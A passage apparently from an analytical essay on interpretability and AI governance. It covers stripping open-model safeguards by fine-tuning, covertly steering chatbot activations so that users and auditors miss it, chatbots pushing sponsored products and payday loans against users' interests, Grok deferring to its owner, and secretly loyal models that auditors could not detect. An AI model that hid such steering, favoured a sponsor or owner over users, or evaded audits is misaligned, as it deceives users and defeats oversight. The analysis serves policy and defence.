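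*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety researchers, defends interpretability with a comparison from biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to study defences have certainly created a threat and may never find the vaccine. Scientists who develop a vaccine against a whole family of viruses improve the defence without creating any new threat. Interpretability is supposed to resemble the vaccine for six reasons:

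- A developer can act at once on what a tool reveals, for example by turning off a dangerous model, whereas making a model more capable takes further work.
- The tools work on existing models, so nobody has to build a more powerful one first.
- Researchers can use them during training, before anyone deploys the model.
- Methods for one kind of network often carry over to others.
- Automated tools might one day be fast enough to catch dangerous developments while training is still going on, although the essay is unsure about this.
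- Alignment probably can't succeed without detailed understanding, but capabilities can advance by trial and error.

The last reason is the strongest, because trial and error produced most of the progress in capabilities. The first is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a tool's output is reliable enough to act on, and Karvonen and colleagues found that three current tools did not help predict how a model would behave. It also assumes that a defender can turn the model off, which nobody can do once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. The essay itself concedes that detailed work on a single phenomenon may offer defenders almost no advantage, and that researchers could come to understand a system well enough to improve it without understanding why the improvement works.

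*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes the standard example of the danger, a December 2022 paper on a language model design called H3. Most language models use attention, which compares every word fragment in a text with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3's computation grows with the length times its logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 fragments multiplies the work by 10,000 with attention and by roughly 170 with H3. The H3 researchers credited Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it, as an inspiration. A later design called Hyena built on H3 and drew on the same work. Anthropic's study had therefore helped people look for more efficient models, although that was not its purpose.

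H3 shows that interpretability can inspire capabilities research, but not that the effect is large. One commenter on that post knew of no capability advance credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew, but warned against drawing much comfort from this. Few ideas of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence, and one success could have a very large effect.

Another participant thought the whole field was probably doing net harm. They argued that alignment is harder than capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so a finding that could serve either will mostly serve capabilities. A third replied that this doesn't follow. If capabilities are easy because there are many ways to improve a model, one more way adds little, but a single workable method could help alignment a great deal because it has hardly any. On this view, a finding's effect depends on how much each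 side lacks it, and the number of people who could use it is a poor guide to that.

The lack of damage so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tools have been weak. A method that reveals little about a model can't do much for capabilities or alignment, and one good enough to guarantee safety would probably help engineers too. Companies have since started to use interpretability in ordinary model development. Goodfire sells Silico for training and debugging models, a business based partly on the idea that these tools could shorten trial and error. That doesn't prove they make models more capable, but a track record from 2023 is weak evidence about tools that engineers use every day.

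A common compromise is to share the riskiest results only with a trusted group and publish the rest. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* recommends keeping this option open, and some participants in the H3 discussion would also choose narrower research topics, such as what a model values, whose results are hard to use for anything but alignment. But a small group catches fewer errors, and narrow projects are less likely to reveal unexpected problems. Researchers also have to judge whether a result is risky before they publish it, because they can't withdraw it afterwards.

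### Who gains from a publication

An earlier dispute, over OpenAI's language model GPT-2, led to a more systematic way of weighing publication. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model because it feared that people would mass-produce fake text. Its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the manufacturer time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether that practice suits AI and set out factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

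One factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Publication makes little difference to a group that could have made the discovery itself, or to one that can't apply it. Groups in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. Which groups these are depends on what the researcher publishes. An idea is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

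How much publication matters varies a lot between interpretability results. A direction computed from the difference between two averages is easy to find again, so withholding it achieves little. Few attackers would pay to build a feature set for a very large model, so publishing one gives them something they would otherwise lack. This still matters less for misuse than it might, since they could fine-tune the model instead. Capabilities researchers in large companies can apply almost anything they read, but they also have many ideas of their own, so an average paper should change their progress only slightly.

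Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result, because every research group could use it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Whether to publish a flaw also depends on whether a good defence exists. Software flaws usually have one, since a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the key that opened all of them, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. The developer of a closed model can respond to a weakness much as a programmer responds to a software flaw, by retraining the model, adding a monitor or withdrawing it. A weakness in a released model is more like the flaw in the locks, because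 the developer can design the next model differently but can't change the copies people already have.

How quickly a defence spreads depends on who controls the system that needs fixing. The provider of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, just as a company can change its website. For open models, as Tse and colleagues point out, a fix works only where the people who built on the model choose to adopt it. Some of them won't hear about it, and those who misuse the model have no reason to install it.

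Attackers can also sometimes exploit a defence. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles left after a detector had filtered the model's output were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. A published probe carries a similar risk, because people can search for harmful text that it doesn't flag. A company therefore has reason to keep secret the exact probes that guard its service, while publishing how it builds them.

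These factors favour publishing methods for detecting deception or misuse, above all for closed models, whose developers can use them immediately. They count against publishing a specific weakness in a model that people have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe were less favourable to publishing AI research in general, and tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications do more harm than good to security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch those habits. Interpretability research mostly exposes weaknesses in models, and developers can fix these while they still control the models.

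The framework is less useful for judging general insights into how models learn, because it covers deliberate misuse but not the ordinary benefits of science or the wider effects of spreading a technology. So it isn't enough to decide whether a paper like Anthropic's on induction heads should have been published. That depends on how much the paper speeds up AI progress and how bad that would be, and researchers disagree about both.

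### Filtering hazardous training data

The case for openness depends heavily on whether released models can have built-in defences. The most promising defence so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

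Their filter first searched each document for words on a keyword list. More than 91 per cent of the documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored many harmless ones, which lowered the share removed in that phase from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

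The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood, but only about 1/1,800 of the amount of text used in the original training. The defence should stop casual attackers, but the experiment didn't test what a well-funded team could do with a hundred times as much text.

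An advantage of filtering is that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned, as Tse and colleagues observe. That should hold whether someone tries fine-tuning or uses interpretability tools to steer the model.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the information. The filtered models could still use dangerous material that O'Brien and colleagues gave them, as a search tool might. This is a serious gap because many current models can search the web. The experiment also used small models and tested them on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

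Results elsewhere vary. Casper and colleagues report that filtering had little effect in a study of gpt-oss, and that developers rarely publish enough about their filters to explain such differences. Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields and less well on narrow topics and general tendencies such as toxicity. It may not be an option for computer security, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

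### Safeguards built to resist tampering

Other researchers use interpretability techniques to make safety training harder to remove. Circuit breaking, one of the methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested, trains the model so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the ones it used to produce, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. For example, harmful text that used to give (0, 3, 4) might now give (5, 0, 0). The new activation has no component along the old direction, so later layers no longer receive the signal they used before. A related method changes activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway.

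Papers that introduce safeguards against fine-tuning often report that they survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that the best of these safeguards last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Those that last longer tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable. Even resistance to thousands of steps might offer little protection, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training text could be a bigger obstacle for attackers than the computation, but nobody has established how big.

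Policy proposals are sometimes more optimistic than these tests justify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers of open models build safeguards into the models themselves. It describes Tampering Attack Resistance as a promising method, though it calls the field early-stage and technically demanding. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use that method because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities.

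The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this less likely, so it makes sense to combine the two. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. A law that required open models to be tamper-proof today would in practice forbid the release of any model with a dangerous capability.

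### Duties on hosting platforms

Most people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. These sites can stop offering a model, though they can't recall it. If a site removes a model whose safeguards someone has stripped, the team that made it still has it, but it becomes harder to find for casual users, who depend on other people's modifications. Tse and colleagues regard the platforms as one of the main remaining places where anyone can check users or monitor use after a release. They also cite Chinese guidance under which model providers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses.

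The practical difficulty is the number of models. Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face struggles to reliably find and remove models that break its rules. Testing thousands of variants thoroughly would take a great deal of computing power. When someone modifies a model and uploads it again, the new page often omits the original developer's restrictions on use. Researchers have developed ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and to hide an identifying mark in the weights. A determined person can defeat both methods, but they would still help platforms sort ordinary uploads, and requiring their use would be modest and feasible. There is much less evidence on how far such requirements reduce harm than on how far filtering does.

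### What public inspection contributes

Open weights also let outsiders check companies' claims about their models, and much of what outsiders know about the limits of interpretability comes from open models. AxBench, for example, could test steering only because Google DeepMind had published both the Gemma 2 models and their features. If both had stayed private, companies could have advertised precise control over their models without anyone outside being able to test it.

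Defenders also benefit more directly, because they can run an open model on their own computers to look for flaws in their software without sending sensitive code to another company or needing its permission. Red teams, which attack a system to test it, can use the same tools as real attackers. Tse and colleagues add that these benefits depend on people with the skill and coordination to act on what they find. Flaws are also easier to find than to remove, for the same reasons that fixes to a released model spread slowly.

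Research on the defences also needs open models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models along with the code, so anyone who doubts that filtering works can try to break it.

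## Steering that users cannot see

Most people use AI through a company's website or app, where they can't download the model and test it. They see the answers but can't tell whether the company has altered the activations that produced them.

Golden Gate Claude was an open demonstration of steering. Anthropic told the public which feature it had amplified, and the model's constant talk about the bridge would have exposed the change anyway. A company that wanted to favour a product, a political view or its owner's interests would steer its model more subtly and not disclose it.

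### How a hidden adjustment would work

In the earlier three-number example, suppose the direction v represents a hotel chain that pays the company. Adding 5v raised the reading from 0.6 to 5.6, and in a real model a push that large might bring the chain into every answer. Adding 0.5v to h = (2, 1, 0) gives (2, 1.3, 0.4) and raises the reading only to 1.1. A push of that size might only make the chain come up somewhat more often when someone asks for a hotel. The company could also use a probe to detect when a user is planning a trip, and add the direction only then. Anyone who tested the model on other subjects would get the unaltered version.

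A traveller who asks a steered model for advice receives an ordinary recommendation with plausible reasons, which the unaltered model might also have written. The steering changes only how often each recommendation appears. Suppose the unaltered model recommends a particular chain in 20 per cent of answers and the steered one does so in 30 per cent. Someone would need about 290 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A traveller asks once or twice and has no unaltered version for comparison.

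Asking the model doesn't help much either. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, note that language models are highly unreliable at describing how they reached an answer. A model can sometimes repeat a hidden instruction, because it processes the instruction as text along with the user's question. A steering direction is a list of numbers added partway through the computation, so there is no text to repeat.

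A developer can steer its own closed model, but its business customers usually can't. But a business could steer an open-weight model that it hosts itself, and its users might not know which model they are talking to.

A company that wants a model to help sell hotel rooms would probably still do better to prompt it than to steer it, since prompting beat steering in the AxBench tests. The advantage of steering for such a company is concealment, which matters only if users and regulators would object to what the company is doing.

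### Sponsored recommendations

A company can get a model to act against its users' interests without pushing it hard. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. In the main experiment, an assistant helped a user choose between a cheap flight and a more expensive one that would earn the company a commission. According to Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study, the researchers deliberately worded the company's interest as a suggestion to see how far each of 23 models would favor the company without being ordered to.

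Most of the models put the company first in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 per cent of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much, and GPT 5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options 94 per cent of the time. Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, described another test in an interview with Yashee, *As chatbots serve ads*. Users with money troubles asked for help, and the sponsor was a payday lender, whose very high interest rates can trap borrowers in debt. All but one of the models recommended the loans more than 60 per cent of the time.

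These experiments used prompts, so they don't measure how well steering would work, but they suggest that a model's training gives users little protection against a company that wants to exploit them, whatever method it uses.

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment with 179 people, most of whom did not recognise that a chatbot was manipulating them with advertisements. Liu points out that an advertisement on Instagram is visibly contained in a post, whereas one in a chatbot's answer can begin mid-sentence.

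OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to Portfolio, they appear as separate items on the screen, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answers. Because the advertisements are visibly separate, they can't themselves contain the subtler distortions that Wu and colleagues studied. But users can't check OpenAI's claim about the answers, which could be steered, prompted or trained to agree with the advertisements beside them.

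### What happened to Grok

The best-documented cases of a company altering a deployed chatbot in its owner's favour involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, X users found that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The change kept it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who had joined the company.

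On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt. It restored the earlier version and promised to publish its system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that someone had got around its existing review process for prompt changes.

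Two months later Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a change to other software had unexpectedly brought old instructions back into use, an explanation users discuss on the forum page *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed the directive behind the answers.

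xAI says all of these incidents came from changes to the text of Grok's instructions. Nobody has shown that xAI altered Grok's internals in any of them, and no company is publicly known to have secretly steered a deployed model's features.

The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. It suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its word probabilities, but nobody outside the company knows the cause. When someone called for more transparency about such methods, an xAI engineer replied "Good point".

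The lack of a known case of covert steering is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the Grok changes came to light in ways that wouldn't expose steering. The May change was very conspicuous. SpaceDaily reports that Grok also told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the topic, and a steered model would have had no such instruction to report.

Prompts also allow a more careful check, because outsiders can use old prompts to recreate earlier versions of a chatbot and compare them. Reporters at the New York Times did this with Grok, asking it 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025 the updates had moved the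 answers to more than half the questions to the right and about a third to the left. If xAI had used steering instead, the reporters would have needed the old steering directions and an interface for applying them to the model.

The prompt doesn't explain everything a model does, though. Also in July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison extracted the system prompt and the search tool's instructions and found no mention of Musk in either. His best guess was that the model had learned in training who owned xAI. The company gave a similar explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. It said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI then changed the prompt to tell the model to rely on independent analysis, according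 to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). So a model can favour its owner without a written instruction to do so, and perhaps without anyone intending it.

### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of a deliberate and much more ambitious version of this, in which a few people inside an AI company use its models to seize power. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse to cooperate. AI systems able to do that work would remove this check. If insiders secretly trained such systems to be loyal to them, and governments and armies then adopted the systems, the insiders would control a workforce without anyone else knowing. Systems that help build their successors could pass this loyalty on to every later model.

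A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, which someone has deliberately put into the model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the Grok 4 searches to illustrate such behaviour, without claiming that xAI intended them. It also describes an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who fine-tuned models from Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 family to favour someone under specific conditions. Auditors with black-box access and realistic resources couldn't tell the altered models from normal ones. Questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

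Feature steering would be a poor way to create a loyalty like this, because it lasts only while someone keeps the altered software running on every server, where other engineers might find it. A loyalty trained into the weights is copied along with the model. Interpretability matters more here for detecting loyalties than for creating them. Auditors could compare how a model represents one executive with how it represents similar people, and look for signs that the executive's wishes have a special influence on its actions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that these signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person, and that a loyalty with a narrow trigger may leave fewer traces.

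Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) treats secret loyalties as a serious threat but argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires unwanted goals by accident. A defender who knows how an attacker might install a loyalty can install one in a test model and study the result. An attacker will probably need an AI research assistant, so the company can watch for suspicious requests to it. Once the company has caught an attacker, it can exclude that person and retrain the model. Banerjee also thinks companies need to test for loyalty to only a short list of people, with about 25 high-priority names and perhaps 500 to 2,000 company insiders. At 100 test conversations per person, testing for 2,000 people would take 200,000 conversations, which a laboratory could easily run.

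His other argument is that different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so a government could use several models to check one another's work. This is a good reason not to depend on a single supplier, but the check fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which Banerjee considers more likely than not. Watching requests may also fail, because the people he worries about most include company leaders, who he says can bypass monitoring, so someone outside their control would have to keep the records.

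A reader of Banerjee's essay raised a more basic doubt, that "loyalty" hardly applies to a program that doesn't exist continuously between conversations. But the definition concerns only what a model does, and a model that favours the same person in a million separate conversations would serve that person well even if it remembered none of them.

How urgent this is depends on what models can do. Banerjee thinks the danger becomes catastrophic once AI systems can automate AI research, because a model could then train its loyalty into its successors. He expects the risk to become serious within a few years. The published experiments concern only narrow loyalties in small models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, concludes that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with loyalties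 that a company admits to, but that hidden ones require technical defences. That seems right, and it gives outsiders a strong claim to read a model's internals but a much weaker claim to steer them.

### The case for leaving steering with the developer

One good reason for developers to keep control over steering their own models is responsibility. If a model gives dangerous advice, the public and the courts can hold the developer responsible, but only if it is the model the developer made and tested. Once customers steer it in their own ways, each version is slightly different, and nobody has tested most of them.

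Steering also has side effects that the person doing it may not expect. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers changed the model's internal representation of the user to that of a person with low socioeconomic status, it falsely claimed that no direct flights were available. A developer is more likely than a small business to catch such errors because it can test a change against millions of earlier conversations.

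A developer can also correct a fault for all users at once. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes how Anthropic, after Golden Gate Claude, studied whether steering could reduce social bias in its models. If such a correction worked, a developer could apply it within hours and remove it as quickly if it caused trouble.

But the Grok incidents count against giving a developer sole control. The access that lets a company fix a fault for every user in an afternoon also lets an employee or the owner introduce one. xAI reversed the May change quickly, but the public had already noticed it. There is a good case for letting developers steer their models, as long as they disclose it.

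### Letting users see the model's picture of them

Users have a claim to know how a model is treating them. Chen and colleagues built a system called TalkTuner to study what happens when people can see and change a model's assumptions about them. It used an open-weight Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, and probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The researchers needed to train the probes on conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had language models play users and generated 13,900 conversations. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the traits with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used steering directions from a second set of probes to change the model's representation of a trait, and asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 judged that the answers matched the trait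 in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 80 to 93 per cent when the researchers steered with the original reading probes. Sadeghi and Becker later measured the same difference between reading and steering directions.

The dashboard beside the chat showed the model's current estimate of each trait and its confidence as a percentage. A user could fix a trait at a chosen value and have the model answer again. Nineteen people used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat window, then one with the dashboard, and then one that also had the controls.

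After six turns of conversation, the model's guesses about users' age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women. Even a wrong guess could help explain the model's answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model represented him as a woman.

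Nearly half the participants found biased behaviour by changing the settings. When one of them set socioeconomic status to low, the model planned eight days in the Maldives instead of the ten he had asked for. Three participants got more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. Another woman also got better answers that way, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match who she was. The researchers hadn't anticipated some of these biases, so the users were doing useful testing as well as getting better advice.

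People liked having the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to see what the model had inferred about them at 6.1 and their wish for the controls at 6.0. They trusted the chatbot more when its guesses were right and often trusted it less after discovering stereotypes, as they should with a good dashboard. But the study had only 19 participants, 16 of them students or researchers, and used a model far weaker than current ones. It is good evidence that ordinary users can do something worthwhile with a simple view of a model's internals, but we can't infer much from it about how many would choose to use one.

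Some later work strengthens the user's claim. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models inferred users' traits from stereotypes in a conversation, and for some groups kept doing so after the user explicitly stated a different identity. Steering the activations towards the stated identity reduced the effect. Users therefore can't always correct a wrong assumption by telling the model it is wrong, and a control that acts on the activations may work when that fails.

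The tests of sponsored recommendations show how such assumptions can harm users. Liu told Yashee that in one setting, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored product to 74 per cent of users whose requests suggested a high income and to 27 per cent of those who seemed poor. In a few other settings, poorer users fared worse. A user who could see that a model had classed them as wealthy would at least have a reason to ask for cheaper options.

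### The privacy of inferred traits

Showing users what a model assumes about them requires running probes, which creates a privacy problem. The model may have guessed a user's age or income without the user ever mentioning it. That guess is normally spread over thousands of numbers that vanish when the computation ends, but a probe turns it into a stored record that a company can sell, leak or hand to the police. Seven participants in the TalkTuner study worried about privacy, three of them specifically about targeted advertising.

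Still, leaving the activations unread doesn't protect people from unequal treatment, because the model's assumptions about them affect its answers either way. One participant said that if the model was always going to have a picture of her, she would rather see it and adjust it. As a reasonable compromise, a company could run the probes only when a user opens the dashboard, show the results to that user alone, and store nothing. It could check for bias across the whole service with invented users, as Chen and colleagues did to train their probes.

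The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait, such as sexual orientation, gets the same legal protection as a direct statement of it. A stored probe score for a user's sexuality or religion would probably fall under that rule. Income and education aren't specially protected traits, although a company could make a lot of money from knowing them.

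Some controls also can't belong to the user. A service that estimates age to protect children can't let a twelve-year-old set the estimate to "adult".

### Corrections by customers and experts

A hospital or bank that builds on a model has a different claim to control its internals, because its staff know far more about medicine or lending than the developer does and will see errors that the developer's tests miss. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, has proposed tools that would let these experts question a model's behaviour, get explanations in terms they understand, and give instructions for specific corrections. The experts wouldn't need to know how the model works inside, because automated interpretability tools would turn those instructions into changes to the model.

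This lets the people best able to judge what is wrong do so. But it depends heavily on explanations that the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested could not reliably provide. A cardiologist who approves a correction because of a plausible but false explanation could make the model worse. It would be safer to treat each correction as a hypothesis and test the model's answers before and after it, including on unrelated subjects.

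Experts may also ask for changes that serve their employers' interests. A bank's lending specialist might request a correction that makes the model more accurate about mortgages, or one that makes it less likely to mention a competitor's lower rate, and the two requests could look alike. Customers should be able to request the first kind. With a closed model, the developer would have to make the changes, so it could refuse the second kind. If a bank steers an open model on its own computers, nobody can refuse the change, so the law has to assign responsibility afterwards.

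### Who answers for a steered model

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models place duties on whoever provides the model. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The main indication is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

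Steering comes nowhere near that. Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the training computation is six operations per weight per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. To find a steering direction from the difference of two averages, a company might run the model on 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each, at about two operations per weight per token:

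2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁵) = 2.8 × 10¹⁶

This is one 75-millionth of the threshold. Applying the direction afterwards takes a few thousand additions per token, while the model performs about 140 billion operations. So the test misses steering, as well as nearly all fine-tuning, including the kind that removes a model's safeguards.

The Commission had a defensible reason for a high threshold, because it would be absurd to demand a model developer's full documentation from every business that makes a small adjustment. But the amount of computation used in a modification is a bad measure of how much it changes a model's behaviour. A better criterion would be whether the modification substantially changes the model's results on a fixed set of safety and honesty tests. That would be more expensive to apply, so it might make sense only for services with many users or in fields like health and finance.

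The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, comes closer. It covers software, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer, however little computation the modification took. A business that steered an open model into giving harmful medical advice could be liable for the injury. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who overpaid for a flight couldn't use it to recover the money.

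American regulators have instead focused on deception. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on AI systems whose makers secretly distort the answers. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026), the agency reasons that AI companies have marketed their products as tools for getting the best available answer, so steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can deceive them, which existing law forbids. "Steering" here has its everyday meaning, so the statement would apply equally to a prompt, further training or a change in activations. That is the right approach, since the harm to the user is the same.

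The proposal has serious limits. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), it is mainly about ideology and singles out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems as something that might push companies into deceptive steering. Its reasoning also works best for questions with a correct answer, and the question of which hotel to book often has none. When the FTC published the proposal, it did not say whether or when it would issue a final version. The comment period ended on 31 July 2026.

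Whoever chose a steering change and put it into service should probably answer for its effects, whether that is the developer, a company that hosts the model or a business that built an app on it. The developer of an open model can't know what a bank does with its copy. A hosting company that offers steering as a service should share responsibility for any feature it knew to be dangerous.

### Logs, disclosure and attestation

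These rules will have little effect if nobody can find out that steering took place. One remedy is a public log of every change to a deployed model. xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts was a step towards this, and the New York Times comparison shows what outsiders can do once they have old prompts. But a log of prompts wouldn't have explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views, and it wouldn't record steering. A useful log would also have to include changes to weights and activations.

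Readers can understand a published prompt but not a list of 8,000 numbers, so the log entry for a steering direction should state its purpose, who approved it and how it changed the model's answers in tests. Publishing every detail of a direction that prevents misuse could help people get around it, so the company could give those details to an auditor and publish only the purpose. A bigger weakness is that the company writes the log itself, and someone who bypasses the review process, as happened at xAI, won't make an honest entry.

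Disclosure duties are easier to impose, but they mostly affect companies that intend to obey the law. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company could avoid deceiving people under the FTC's proposal by telling them repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for. A company could comply with a general warning that few people would remember while booking a flight. A label on the recommendation itself would be much better, because users could discount the advice when it matters without having to understand how the company produced it.

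Cryptographic attestation could partly close that gap. An auditor examines the whole system, including the weights, prompt, software and any steering directions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. Changing a single number in the system would change the fingerprint. When the company runs the model, a secure chip in the server computes and signs a fingerprint of what the server has loaded. The user's app then checks that the two fingerprints match. This addresses a commenter's complaint, posted on the forum page about Grok after the July incident, that xAI had tested one version of the system and released another.

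Attestation proves that the model is the one the auditor examined, but any bias the auditor missed would still reach every user. The fingerprint also has to cover everything that can affect the answer. Otherwise, a company could load a steering direction later, as ordinary data, without changing the fingerprint. Developers also change their systems so often that auditors would struggle to keep up. It would be more practical to require attestation first for services where hidden steering could do the most damage, such as those used by armies, courts and election authorities, and to rely on logs and labels for the rest.

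## What access to internals adds to an outside audit

The usefulness of an attestation depends on how thoroughly the auditor examined the model. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had little more access than that at the time. Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input-output testing.

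Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try. Auditors have to pick the ones that seem relevant, so they can miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can calculate which change to an input pushes the model fastest towards a failure. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

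Black-box auditors can still borrow some of these methods. Casper and colleagues note that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

Access to internals might also support claims that no number of prompts can. For example, test conversations can show that a model sometimes panders to its users' politics, but they can't show that it never does. Casper and colleagues point out that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. Current models probably won't give such a clean result, since the TalkTuner probes recovered users' age, gender and education from a fairly weak model, and politics probably leaves similar traces. An auditor who finds such traces still has to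 go back to the outputs to show that they affect the answers.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Each also includes everything in the level below it.

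| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, including versions saved during training and versions without safety training; read its written reasoning; switch off safety filters | The system prompt, the intended behaviour, risky topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days |
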